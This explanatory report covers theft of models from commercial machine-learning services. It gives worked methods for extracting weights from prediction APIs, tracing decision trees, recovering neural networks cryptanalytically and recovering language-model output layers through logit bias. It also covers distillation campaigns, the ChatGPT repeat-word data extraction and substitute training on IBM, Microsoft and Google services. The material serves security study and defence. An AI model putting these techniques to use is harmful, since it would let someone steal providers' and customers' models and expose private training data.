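# Theft of AI technology from commercial providers such as IBM and Microsoft, and the security of machine-learning services

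## What a machine-learning service holds and how it can be taken

A machine-learning service lets customers rent a model, or tools for training one, that runs on a provider's computers. A model is a program that has learned from examples how to label, predict or write something new. IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out models that sort text or make predictions from a customer's records. OpenAI and Anthropic rent out large language models, which write prose and code. Customers send in data and get answers back, but the model stays on the provider's computers.

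Providers have commercial reasons for this arrangement. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that a provider can recover the high one-time cost of training by charging for every query. The paper calls a model "black-box" if customers can only query it and "white-box" if they can download it. OpenAI has also given a security reason, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The company said in October 2023 that it offered its most capable models only through an interface to keep control of the sensitive parts, which it shared with no outside firm except Microsoft.

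The distinction between renting out access to a model and handing it over is not always clear. Microsoft sells some of its language features as containers, which are packaged software that customers run on their own machines. Many services also let customers upload their own data and have the provider train a model on it, so a provider's data centre holds its customers' models as well as its own. Theft of a customer's model harms that customer first.

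### One query, from input to bill

Microsoft's *Analyze sentiment*, a training page for the company's text-analysis service, gives an example of judging whether a piece of writing is positive, neutral or negative. A customer's program sends the text "Good morning!" to the API, the interface through which outside programs reach the service. The model in Microsoft's data centre processes the text, and the service returns the label "positive" with three confidence scores: 0.89 for positive, 0.1 for neutral and 0.01 for negative. A confidence score is the probability that a model assigns to an answer. According to Microsoft's *How to* guide, the three scores in this service always add up to 1.

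The provider then charges by usage. Microsoft's *Add natural language capabilities with a single API call* counts one "text record" for each 1,000 characters or part of them, with 5,000 records free each month. "Good morning!" uses one record and a document of 7,500 characters uses eight. IBM sells a comparable service, Watson Natural Language Understanding, which is free for 30,000 items a month and costs from $0.003 an item on the paid plan. Microsoft will retire the sentiment feature in March 2029, but services of this kind ordinarily take a request, return a scored answer and charge by usage.

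To answer a request, the model combines the text with its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Suppose a toy model counts the words "good" and "awful" and has learned three numbers: a weight of 2 for "good", a weight of −3 for "awful" and a constant of 0.1. "Good morning!" contains one "good" and no "awful", so the total is 2 + 0.1 = 2.1. This total is a logit, the raw score behind a probability. The model converts a logit *z* into a probability between 0 and 1 by computing 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718. For 2.1, the result is 0.89. Anyone who knows the three numbers and the rule for combining them has the whole model and can run it without paying the provider.

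A model with three labels produces three logits. The usual way to turn them into scores is to raise e to the power of each and divide each result by the sum of all three. Logits of 4.5, 2.3 and 0 would give 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, the scores in Microsoft's example. Microsoft does not return those logits, but an attacker can calculate them from the scores, up to a constant that shifts all three equally. The calculation is more accurate when a service returns more decimals. The sample output in IBM's *Tone classification*, which documents a software library and not a rented API, gives 0.6896854620082722 as the confidence that a thank-you message is "excited". A number like that carries far more information about the model than the word "excited" alone would.

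### What a thief can take

The weights are usually the most valuable single item because they condense everything that went into training, including the computing time, the data and the engineers' improvements (RAND, 2024). This study of how to protect weights, by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief who has the weights therefore avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. He also escapes the provider's monitoring and restrictions on use. The size of a large model's weights gives them some protection, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to spot than that of a short document.

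To run stolen weights, a thief also needs the architecture, the plan by which the model arranges its calculations, which is much harder to guard than the weights. RAND notes that it is small enough for an engineer to memorize, that many employees need to know it, and that a thief might work it out from the weights anyway. The training settings, such as how large a correction the model makes after each error, are just as compact. An outsider may be able to learn these details without an insider's help. *Artificial intelligence and the implications of reverse engineering* (2018), a note by the law firm CMS, describes how researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics trained a second model to predict them from a black-box model's answers. On their own, though, the architecture and settings do little more than save a competitor some trial and error.

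Training data varies more in value. Developers of language models collect much of theirs from public sources or buy it from dealers who also sell to others, so a thief gains less from a copy. A thief gains more from health records or a bank's transactions because no outsider can lawfully assemble them, and their theft harms the people they describe as well as the company.

Source code and methods may be worth more than any one model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a stolen model, which the thief can use at once, from a stolen method, which improves every model the thief trains afterwards. It uses the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned this method before publication could have made each of its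 own models much more usable. Better methods also save a lot of money. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief without computers, data and engineers could do little with a stolen method, but might still sell it to someone who has them.

A service's answers are worth taking in quantity because they can be used to train another model, which is called distillation. Somebody might send 10,000 hotel reviews to a sentiment service, store each review with the scores that came back, and train a small model on the pairs until it gives similar scores. At IBM's starting price, 10,000 items cost $30, and they would fit within the free monthly allowance. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model is disputed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a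 coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, uses the term "adversarial distillation" for systematically using a model's outputs or reasoning, without permission, to train or improve another model.

How much a distiller saves is less certain. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the saving at a large share of the time and cost of independent development but gives no figure, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer. In *Hype or Reality?*, a blog post by atakancetinsoy (2016), the small provider BigML had already objected to calling this theft. It argued that any model open to queries can be used to label data, and that a person who looked up enough air fares could reproduce an airline's pricing without seeing its software. The comparison is right about the mechanics, but it does not settle whether a customer who has agreed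 to terms forbidding the practice may do it anyway.

The last item is paid access. Anyone who has another customer's password or key can send queries at that customer's expense and under that customer's name. The false identity is useful to anyone the provider would refuse to serve. Anthropic, for instance, does not sell access to its Claude models in China, and resellers have built a business on getting around that restriction.

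All of these thefts except the last leave the owner with everything they had before. A copied file is still on the server and the service keeps answering customers, so a provider may not notice that a model has been stolen. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national-security specialists RAND consulted added that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but it is a reason not to estimate the total number of thefts from the known cases.

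Taking a model through its answers is even harder to recognise, because the attacker may do only what ordinary customers do. The provider has a record of every query but has to infer its purpose. In the campaign that OpenAI described, the operators extracted protected reasoning by manipulating exchanges with the model, without breaking encryption or entering a database. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for data analysis with complete reasoning, which looks harmless on its own but not when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

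### The attackers and their routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grade attackers by people, time and money. The lowest grade is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. The highest is a state that assigns a thousand specialists and up to $1 billion to one operation over several years. Criminal syndicates, with around ten professionals and $1 million, fall in between. The study puts disloyal employees at the same level as syndicates. They have far less money but are already inside, and a robust defence against either group costs about the same.

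Competitors don't fit this scale well. A competitor that hires industrial spies belongs with the syndicates, but one that distils a provider's model needs only accounts and patience, not skill at breaking in. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models since at least late 2024. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), describes access through the providers' own APIs, cloud companies and resellers who hide the customer's identity.

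| Route | What the attacker needs | What leaves | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating a model from its answers | An account and detailed scores | The weights of a simple model, or part of a large one | The provider, if it studies query patterns |
| Training a copy on answers | Accounts, many queries, computers for training | Outputs in bulk | The provider, from volume and repetition |
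| Breaking into the provider | A software flaw, a stolen login or a misconfigured server | Weights, code, data | Security staff, perhaps years later |
| Attacking training systems | A way into shared code, tools or storage | Data, passwords, unfinished models | The provider's engineers or the tool's maintainers |
| Stealing access | A customer's password or key | Paid queries and their answers | The customer, when the bill arrives |
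| Copying from inside | A job with access to the files | Weights, code, methods | The employer, if it logs copying; perhaps nobody, if a method leaves by memory |

Real operations combine these methods. A stolen password can open the way to a training system, and an employee can help an outside intruder. RAND's first study, in 2024, counted 38 separate techniques for getting at weights, most of which attackers had already used in the real world. The experts behind it largely agreed about ordinary hacking and agreed that insiders were a serious danger. Most said that nobody could be sure how feasible the techniques specific to AI were, including extraction and distillation. The accusations of 2026 have made that doubt look dated for distillation. Many of the cheapest techniques depend on the defender's mistakes. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exposed passwords,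 misconfigured systems and former employees as workable openings even for an amateur with $1,000.

### Where the worry about IBM and Microsoft comes from

This subject became associated with IBM and Microsoft through a 2016 Quartz story, *Stealing an AI algorithm and its underlying data*, which told general readers about an attack that Tramèr and colleagues had just published. The story compared an API to a friend who gives fashion advice by text message. If you ask whether a shirt matches a pair of trousers, the friend answers and gives some indication of how sure they are. After thousands of such questions, you can predict what the friend would say about clothes you never mentioned. The story concluded that an attacker could "steal AI products from companies like Microsoft and IBM" and pay nothing to run them.

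In the work that Quartz described, Tramèr and colleagues attacked two commercial services, Amazon's and BigML's. They copied models they had trained themselves, in their own accounts, as stand-ins for a victim's, so they stole nothing from any company.

The extrapolation to Microsoft had some basis. The researchers had read the documentation of its service and found that it returned precise confidence scores, which their best attacks relied on, and that customers could not download their models. BigML's reply also gave the extrapolation some support. It denied any threat to BigML, whose customers could download their own models and query them for free, but acknowledged that the research might matter to Microsoft's and Amazon's services, which charged for each prediction. BigML was also advertising its own way of charging. The researchers' survey of services does not include IBM. The story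 included IBM because of the general argument that a model which answers queries with scores is open to this kind of copying. Other researchers later tested attacks on services from both IBM and Microsoft.

Quartz also reported the method's limits. Large numbers of queries cost money and may alert the provider, and Thomas Ristenpart, one of the researchers, said that deeper neural networks, the many-layered models behind most current AI, were still a difficulty. The models that the team took from Amazon and BigML were much simpler logistic regressions and decision trees. A logistic regression is the same kind of model as the three-number toy above, with more numbers. Retellings dropped these qualifications, and by 2018 CMS was telling its clients that the team had worked out the inner settings of a deep neural network hosted on the two services.

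## Calculating a model's parameters from its answers

In the attack that Quartz reported in 2016, each answer from a service gives the attacker an equation whose unknowns are the model's weights. With enough equations, the attacker can solve for the weights. Researchers use the term "model extraction" for rebuilding a model from its answers. This attack is the most exact form, because the attacker gets the provider's own weights rather than a model trained to behave similarly. Thomas Ristenpart told Quartz that the attack was "kind of a high-school level exercise", which is fair for the simplest models. Neural networks are much harder to extract. After ten years, researchers can recover small networks whole, but only the last layer of a few commercial language models.

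### Solving for a logistic regression

The toy model that scored "Good morning!" was a logistic regression. Its last step, which turns the total into a probability, runs backwards as easily as forwards. If the service returns the probability *p* for an input *x*, then

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*

where ln is the natural logarithm, *b* is the constant, and *w*·*x* means each input number times its weight, all added up. The attacker chose *x* and has received *p*, so only the weights and the constant are unknown. A model with *d* weights has *d* + 1 unknowns, and *d* + 1 suitably different queries are enough to find them.

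Suppose a model has the weights 2 and −1 and the constant 0.5. An attacker who knows none of these sends three inputs:

| Input | Score returned | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | What this equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | *b* |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | *w*₁ + *b* |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | *w*₂ + *b* |

The top row gives the constant as 0.498. Subtracting that from the other two rows gives weights of 2.000 and −0.996. The remaining errors come from the service's rounding to three decimals.

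Coarser rounding does little to protect the provider. With scores of 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the same calculation gives weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49. The copy's scores are slightly off, but its labels hardly change, because it switches from one label to the other along the line *x*₂ = 1.995*x*₁ + 0.5 instead of the original's *x*₂ = 2*x*₁ + 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on models with more than two labels. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. BigML was already returning five decimals, while Amazon returned 16 significant digits. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone.

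For the two-label models that the team trained, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's price at the time, this cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on how many weights the model has, not on the amount of training data. A customer could therefore have a provider train a model on a very large data set and then copy it for almost nothing.

With more than two labels, the equations are no longer linear, and no simple formula solves them. The team instead used the same kind of program that trains such models, which starts from a guess and adjusts the weights until they reproduce the collected scores. The largest of these models took 650 queries. The method also worked on small neural networks, which pass the input through a hidden layer of intermediate units before scoring it. With these networks, the program can find weights that fit well but aren't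 the right ones, so the attacker needs more data. For a network with 2,225 weights and constants, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. The calculation took a few minutes at most on an ordinary laptop.

### Tracing a decision tree

A decision tree puts each input through a series of tests, such as whether a size is above 40, until the input reaches an endpoint, or leaf, with a label and a confidence score. The score changes abruptly between leaves rather than smoothly with the input, so there is no equation to solve. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the score to identify the leaf. Two inputs that receive the same label and the same many-digit score have probably reached the same leaf.

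Their example is a tree that sorts objects by size, from 0 to 100, and by colour. The attacker sends a red object of size 50 and notes the score. He then varies only the size, halving the interval each time, and finds that the score changes at 40 and at 60. He tries the other colours and finds that only red leads to this score. The rule for this leaf is therefore "red, with a size between 40 and 60". Every input that produced a new score leads to another leaf, and the attacker repeats the search there until he finds no new scores.

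The method can miss a question in the tree when leaves on both sides of it share a label and a score. BigML inadvertently helped attackers overcome this weakness by accepting queries with missing values. When the tree needed a missing value, BigML returned the answer for that point in the tree and listed the fields it had used. An attacker could start with an empty query and work down from the top, one question at a time. For a tree with 318 leaves, built on tax data, this reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

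The researchers then ran both kinds of attack over the internet, against models in their own accounts:

| Service and model | Queries | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, handwritten digits (logistic regression) | 650 | 70 seconds | $0.07 |
| Amazon, a person's income (logistic regression) | 1,485 | 149 seconds | $0.15 |
| BigML, credit risk (decision tree) | 1,150 | 631 seconds | Set by the model's owner |
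| BigML, how people like their steak (decision tree) | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds | Set by the model's owner |

All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Most of the time was spent waiting for the services to reply. Amazon's income model needed an extra step because the service first sorted numbers such as age into bands and did not disclose the boundaries. The team found them with the same halving search. Amazon had set the boundaries according to the training data, so they also revealed something about that data. According to 311 Institute's *Researchers show stealing an AI is rediculously easy*, Amazon replied that customers could share models only with collaborators, which reduced the risk.

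### Working from labels alone

A provider can withhold the scores and return only the label. The attacker then searches for inputs at which the label changes, since *w*·*x* + *b* is zero there. Each search takes many queries because a choice between two labels conveys at most one bit. Tramèr and colleagues tried this method, which Lowd and Meek had published in 2005, and needed about 2,050 queries on average for a two-label logistic regression, 50 times as many as with scores. They needed only 827 queries for over 99% agreement with the original model when they trained a copy on the labels and chose each new batch of queries from the inputs the copy was least certain about.

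Small neural networks, with around 1,100 weights each, were much harder to copy. Using labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 108,200 queries to reach 99.2% agreement on test data. With scores, they had needed 5,410 to pass 99.9% on the same networks. They doubted that the label-only attack would save money compared with simply paying for predictions. Quartz reported that copying "complex neural networks" took 108,200 queries, without mentioning that this figure applied only when the service hid its scores.

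Someone may also copy a model to learn how to get past a spam filter or a fraud detector. They can test attempts on the copy without alerting the owner, and may be willing to pay for a hundred times as many queries as someone who only wants to save money.

### From a copied model to its training data

A copied model can also reveal the original's training data. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this most clearly with a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. Given a picture, the model returns a probability for each of the 40 names. An earlier technique, model inversion, starts with a blank or arbitrary picture and adjusts its pixels to raise the probability of one name. Because each name stands for one person, the picture comes to resemble that person's face.

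Inversion through a service takes about 20,600 queries for each face, or around 800,000 for all 40. The team first used 41,216 queries to make a close copy of the model, which had 412,160 weights, one for each combination of 10,304 pixels and 40 names. The researchers then recovered all 40 faces by adjusting pictures on their own computer, without sending the service more queries, and the results looked the same as those from the original model. The whole job took about ten hours instead of 16 and used a twentieth of the queries. Inversion produces the picture that the model scores most highly for a name, which can be a recognisable likeness without being any photograph in the training data, so Quartz slightly overstated the result when it wrote that the model had memorised every face.

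Some models contain their training examples. A kernel logistic regression model scores an input by comparing it with stored examples, so solving for its parameters also recovers those examples. Researchers extracted legible handwritten digits from such a model, although no commercial service offered this type at the time.

Large language models can repeat parts of their training text word for word, and an attacker can make them do so without a copy of the weights. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and sometimes produced passages from its training data, including people's contact details. With about $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct verbatim passages.

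### Exact recovery of neural networks

The networks that Tramèr's team copied were tiny, and the method gave no guarantee of finding the true weights. Nicolas Papernot, then a researcher at Penn State University, warned at the time that larger models or hidden scores would make the attack much harder, 311 Institute reported. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) found a way to calculate the weights of deeper networks almost exactly. They treated the network as a cipher and its weights as the secret key. Unlike ciphers, neural networks are not designed to withstand an opponent who chooses the inputs and studies the outputs.

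Their attack depends on ReLU, a rule that many networks apply at each neuron. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As a result, the network's output changes at a constant rate as the input moves, until some neuron crosses zero and the rate changes abruptly. The size of that change depends on the neuron's weights.

Take a network with one neuron, whose output is 3 × max(2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1, 0). The neuron crosses zero at the input (0.5, 0). An attacker who has found this point measures the change in slope there in several directions:

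- Along *x*₁, the slope changes by 6.
- Along *x*₂, it changes by 3, so the first weight is twice as large as the second.
- Along both at once, it changes by 3. Weights of the same sign would have given 9, so the two must have opposite signs.

The weights are therefore in the proportion 2 to −1 or −2 to 1. Their overall size does not matter, because doubling them and the constant while halving the multiplier 3 gives the same output. The attacker still needs their overall sign, which determines on which side of the crossing point the neuron is active. With one neuron the sign is obvious, because the output is flat on the inactive side. In a real network the other neurons obscure this, and finding the signs is a separate and often harder job. Once the attacker has worked out a whole layer, he can calculate what enters the next one and repeat the process there.

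Carlini and colleagues used about three million queries to recover a handwritten-digit recognition network with about 100,000 weights in under an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. The attack assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, could send any numbers as input, and received the raw output at full precision. It also had to find the signs of the weights by trial and error, so the work grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

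Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed the need to guess. They tested their method on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each, about 1.2 million weights. But Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, pointed out that the experiment began with the sizes of the weights already known and recovered only the signs. The existing way of finding the sizes failed in practice beyond the third layer. Liu and colleagues repaired that step and carried out the whole attack on networks with eight hidden layers of only eight neurons each. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy matched the original closely on 73% of the input space.

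Other cryptographers studied services that return only a label. The first such attack, in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), handled networks of up to 100,000 weights within several hours, but its running time again grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) avoided the exponential growth in theory, but its tests relied on access to the inside of the model and left out the time needed to work out which of the collected points belonged to the same neuron. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, estimated that this sorting would take 847 hours for only 2,000 points and found a way to do it in about a minute. They also recovered the image-processing layers of LeNet-5, a small, old network,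 from around two billion labels. Neurons that are active for every input posed a further problem, and *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) proposed recovering their weights through the next layer.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) presented the first complete label-only attack on deep networks trained on real data. The attack recovered networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. Each had about 14,000 weights, and a student could train one on a laptop. The attack found every neuron except those that were never or almost never active, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of random inputs. The smaller networks took about 5 billion queries each and the larger ones about 106 billion. At the $0.0001 that Amazon charged for a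 prediction in 2016, that would be roughly $530,000 and $10.6 million.

Nobody would steal a model this way today, but researchers are removing the obstacles that once seemed to rule it out. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, showed that an attacker who doesn't know an image-recognition network's architecture can work it out from the recovered parameters. In November 2026, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* defeated the only defence that specialists still thought effective, which was to train networks so that their neurons have similar weights and are hard to tell apart.

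These attacks do not work on large language models. Language models take words as input, so an attacker cannot change the input by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes. Many use smoother functions than ReLU. Language models also contain components that these attacks cannot handle, and they are many orders of magnitude larger.

### The last layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, got round these difficulties by starting at the other end. Before a language model chooses its next token, it condenses everything it has computed into a list of numbers, *h*, called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's width. The output layer is a table of weights, *W*, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and it turns the hidden state into one logit per token:

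logits = *Wh*

GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, whereas the open LLaMA models of that period had widths from 4,096 to 8,192. A model like these produces tens of thousands of logits from a few thousand numbers, so the logits cannot vary freely, and the attack measures this restriction.

A model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of two might have an output layer with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Its third logit would then always be the sum of the other two. An attacker who knows none of this might send three prompts and receive the logits (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 4) and (2, 5, 7). The third answer equals 2.6 times the first minus 0.2 times the second, so it adds no new information. More prompts would never produce more than two linearly independent answers, so the attacker can conclude that the width is two.

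For a real model, the attacker puts thousands of answers into a table and computes its singular values, which measure how far the answers spread in each independent direction. For the toy table they are 10.62, 2.28 and 0, and the two above zero again give a width of two. In a real service, rounding leaves the surplus values tiny rather than exactly zero, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the drop came at the 2,047th value.

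The attacker can calculate the output layer, *W*, from the same table, but with one ambiguity. Writing the first two toy answers side by side as columns gives a table with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 4). This table equals *W* multiplied by an unknown two-by-two table, *G*, which here consists of the two hidden states. The attacker knows *WG* but cannot separate *W* from *G*. A model with *WG* as its output layer and hidden states adjusted to match would give the same answers to every prompt.

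Commercial services did not return complete lists of logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely tokens. It also offered a setting called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to stop the model from using a word. An attacker could combine these two features to recover the logits. The attacker adds a large bias *B* to an unlikely token *i*, which lifts it into the top five alongside *R*, the token the model normally ranks first. If the service then returns the log-probabilities *y*ᵢ and *y*_R, token *i*'s original logit minus *R*'s is *y*ᵢ − *y*_R − *B*. For example, if *y*ᵢ is −0.1, *y*_R is −3.1 and *B* is 10, token *i*'s original logit was 7 below *R*'s. Each query measures four tokens, and the attacker repeats the process for as much of the vocabulary as needed.

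With OpenAI's permission, the team tried the attack on five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

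OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right, which makes the result unusually strong evidence for an attack on a commercial model. The researchers also recovered the output layers of ada and babbage, checked them with the company and deleted the data. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, had independently discovered the same weakness and, for under $1,000, estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. They said honest customers could also use the method to detect when a provider had changed a model or to identify which model had produced an answer.

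A thief would gain little from the layer, which holds about 262 million of the 65 billion weights (0.4%) in the largest LLaMA model of the time. The width is more informative because it gives a rival some idea of the model's total size. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer and no obvious way to calculate the one before it.

### The changes to the APIs and what remains possible

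OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested that providers remove logit bias, replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refuse requests that combine it with log-probabilities, since having both made the attack ten times cheaper. Removing only the log-probabilities would not be enough, because an attacker can gradually raise a token's bias until the model chooses it, and the bias required shows how far that token's logit was below the highest one.

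It is not entirely clear how far providers have restricted their APIs since then. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that most commercial providers now reveal only the log-probability of the token actually produced and no longer offer logit bias. Yet *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's API as still offering logit bias and the top token's log-probability, and *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) notes that major hosted APIs document the setting. Providers have probably removed logit bias from some services and models and kept it on others.

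Where a service still lets users add a bias to logits, an attacker can learn more than the differences between logits, which were all the 2024 attack could recover. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered the logits themselves by exploiting the way computers round numbers. The gap between one storable number and the next doubles at each power of two, so a bias that raises a logit just past 32, for instance, gives a more coarsely rounded total than one that leaves it just below. This rounding can change which of two tokens the model chooses, so the choice indicates how large the logits were before the bias was added. Under the paper's stated conditions, 52 queries were enough to find two logits exactly. In a separate test, the researchers recovered the output layer of a small model, a table of 512 by 64 numbers, from its choice of tokens alone.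 They ran their experiments on open models with widely used serving software and did not attack a commercial service. Subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias stopped the leak in their tests.

An attacker can still estimate a model's dimensions after the provider removes logit bias. Ellis and colleagues sent strange prompts, including strings of emoji and Braille, that a model might answer with almost any token. They repeated each prompt until the same large set of tokens had appeared in the replies to every prompt, then applied the singular-value method to the log-probabilities. To estimate the number of layers and the total number of weights, they timed how long the model took to produce its first token. Across 32 open models, their estimates of width were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with more than three billion weights,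 their estimates of the number of layers and total weights were off by about 53%. The method recovers none of the weights themselves, and for a model of that size it needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost over $200,000 at an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens.

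## Training a substitute on a service's answers

Most models behind commercial services are far too large for anyone to calculate their weights. An attacker who only needs a model that behaves like the original can train a substitute on the service's answers. The substitute doesn't need the same architecture, and its weights may be very different from the provider's. Researchers have tried this on image, text and translation services from IBM, Microsoft and Google. Their experiments are the closest evidence for the claim Quartz made about IBM and Microsoft.

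### From collected answers to a working copy

The attacker trains his own model on inputs paired with the service's answers, as with the 10,000 hotel reviews. He leaves some inputs out of the training and uses them to test how often his model gives the same answer as the service.

The training program changes the copy's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over all the stored pairs. The loss measures how far the copy's scores are from the service's. A common version, cross-entropy, multiplies each of the service's scores by the logarithm of the copy's score for the same label, adds up the results and reverses the sign. For "Good morning!", Microsoft's service returned 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. A half-trained copy that gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 has a loss of 0.60. A copy that gave exactly Microsoft's scores would have a loss of 0.38, the lowest possible for this input.

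*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between a copy's accuracy, which is how often it is right, and its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Suppose a service judges ten reviews as positive or negative and gets six right. A copy gives the same answer on nine of them and differs on one that the service had right. Its fidelity is 90%, but its accuracy is 50%. Another model that gets all ten right has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 60%, because it doesn't repeat the service's four mistakes. The second model is better for someone who wants a free product, while the first is better for someone who wants to study the service's weaknesses.

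The strictest standard is functional equivalence, meaning that the copy and the original agree on every possible input. The weight-recovery attacks on small networks aim at this, but training can't be expected to reach it, because a model starts from random weights and sees its examples in random order. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the original's own training pictures, which showed clothing, and repeatedly trained copies on the original's answers. The copies agreed with the original on about 93% of ordinary test pictures, 67% of pictures altered to mislead the original and 60% of random noise. A fidelity figure therefore applies only to the kind of input used in the test.

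### Image services

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *CloudLeak*, copied six models on the image services of five companies:

| Service and task | Who had the model trained | Queries | Cost | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | The researchers | 2,150 | $2.15 | 77.9% | 76.1% |
| Microsoft, flowers | The researchers | 2,550 | $7.65 | 90.7% | 88.1% |
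| IBM, faces of 83 people | The researchers | 3,320 | Not given | 84.9% | 83.7% |
| Google, flowers | The researchers | 2,550 | Not given | 89.2% | 88.1% |
| Face++, facial emotions | Face++ | 2,000 | $1.00 | 72.1% | 70.8% |
| Clarifai, offensive images | Clarifai | 1,500 | $1.80 | 92.1% | 91.6% |

The paper also gives 92.0% for Microsoft's flower model in one place, which would make the copy slightly worse than the original by comparison. The researchers created the models on Microsoft's, IBM's and Google's platforms themselves, by uploading labelled pictures for each platform to train on, and then attacked them as an outsider would. None of these models was the companies' own product. The results suggest that if a business sells access to a model trained on IBM's platform, a customer could copy it. They don't show anyone copying a model that IBM had developed for itself.

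The results also don't show how closely the copies agreed with the originals, because Yu and colleagues reported only accuracy. Two traffic-sign models that are right on 77.9% and 76.1% of signs could in principle agree on as few as 54% of them.

In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) directly measured how often copies agreed with the providers' own models. Using about 12,000 photographs of faces, they made a copy that gave the same emotion as Microsoft's service on about 84% of test pictures. For Amazon's service, agreement was only 64%, perhaps partly because Amazon used eight emotions where the others used seven. Agreement was higher for text. Copies of Microsoft's sentiment service agreed with it on 86% of film reviews and 92% of Yelp reviews, and copies of Amazon's on 84% and 91%.

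### Translators and sentiment services

A translator has no short list of labels to choose from, so it might seem harder to imitate. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, sent about 4.5 million English sentences to each of three commercial translators and trained a model on the German that came back. They scored the results with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a reference. Comparing each copy with a human translation gives its quality, and comparing it with the service's own output gives its agreement:

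| Service | Cost of the answers | Original's quality | Copy's quality | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $12,803 | 32.0 | 31.5 | 65.6 |
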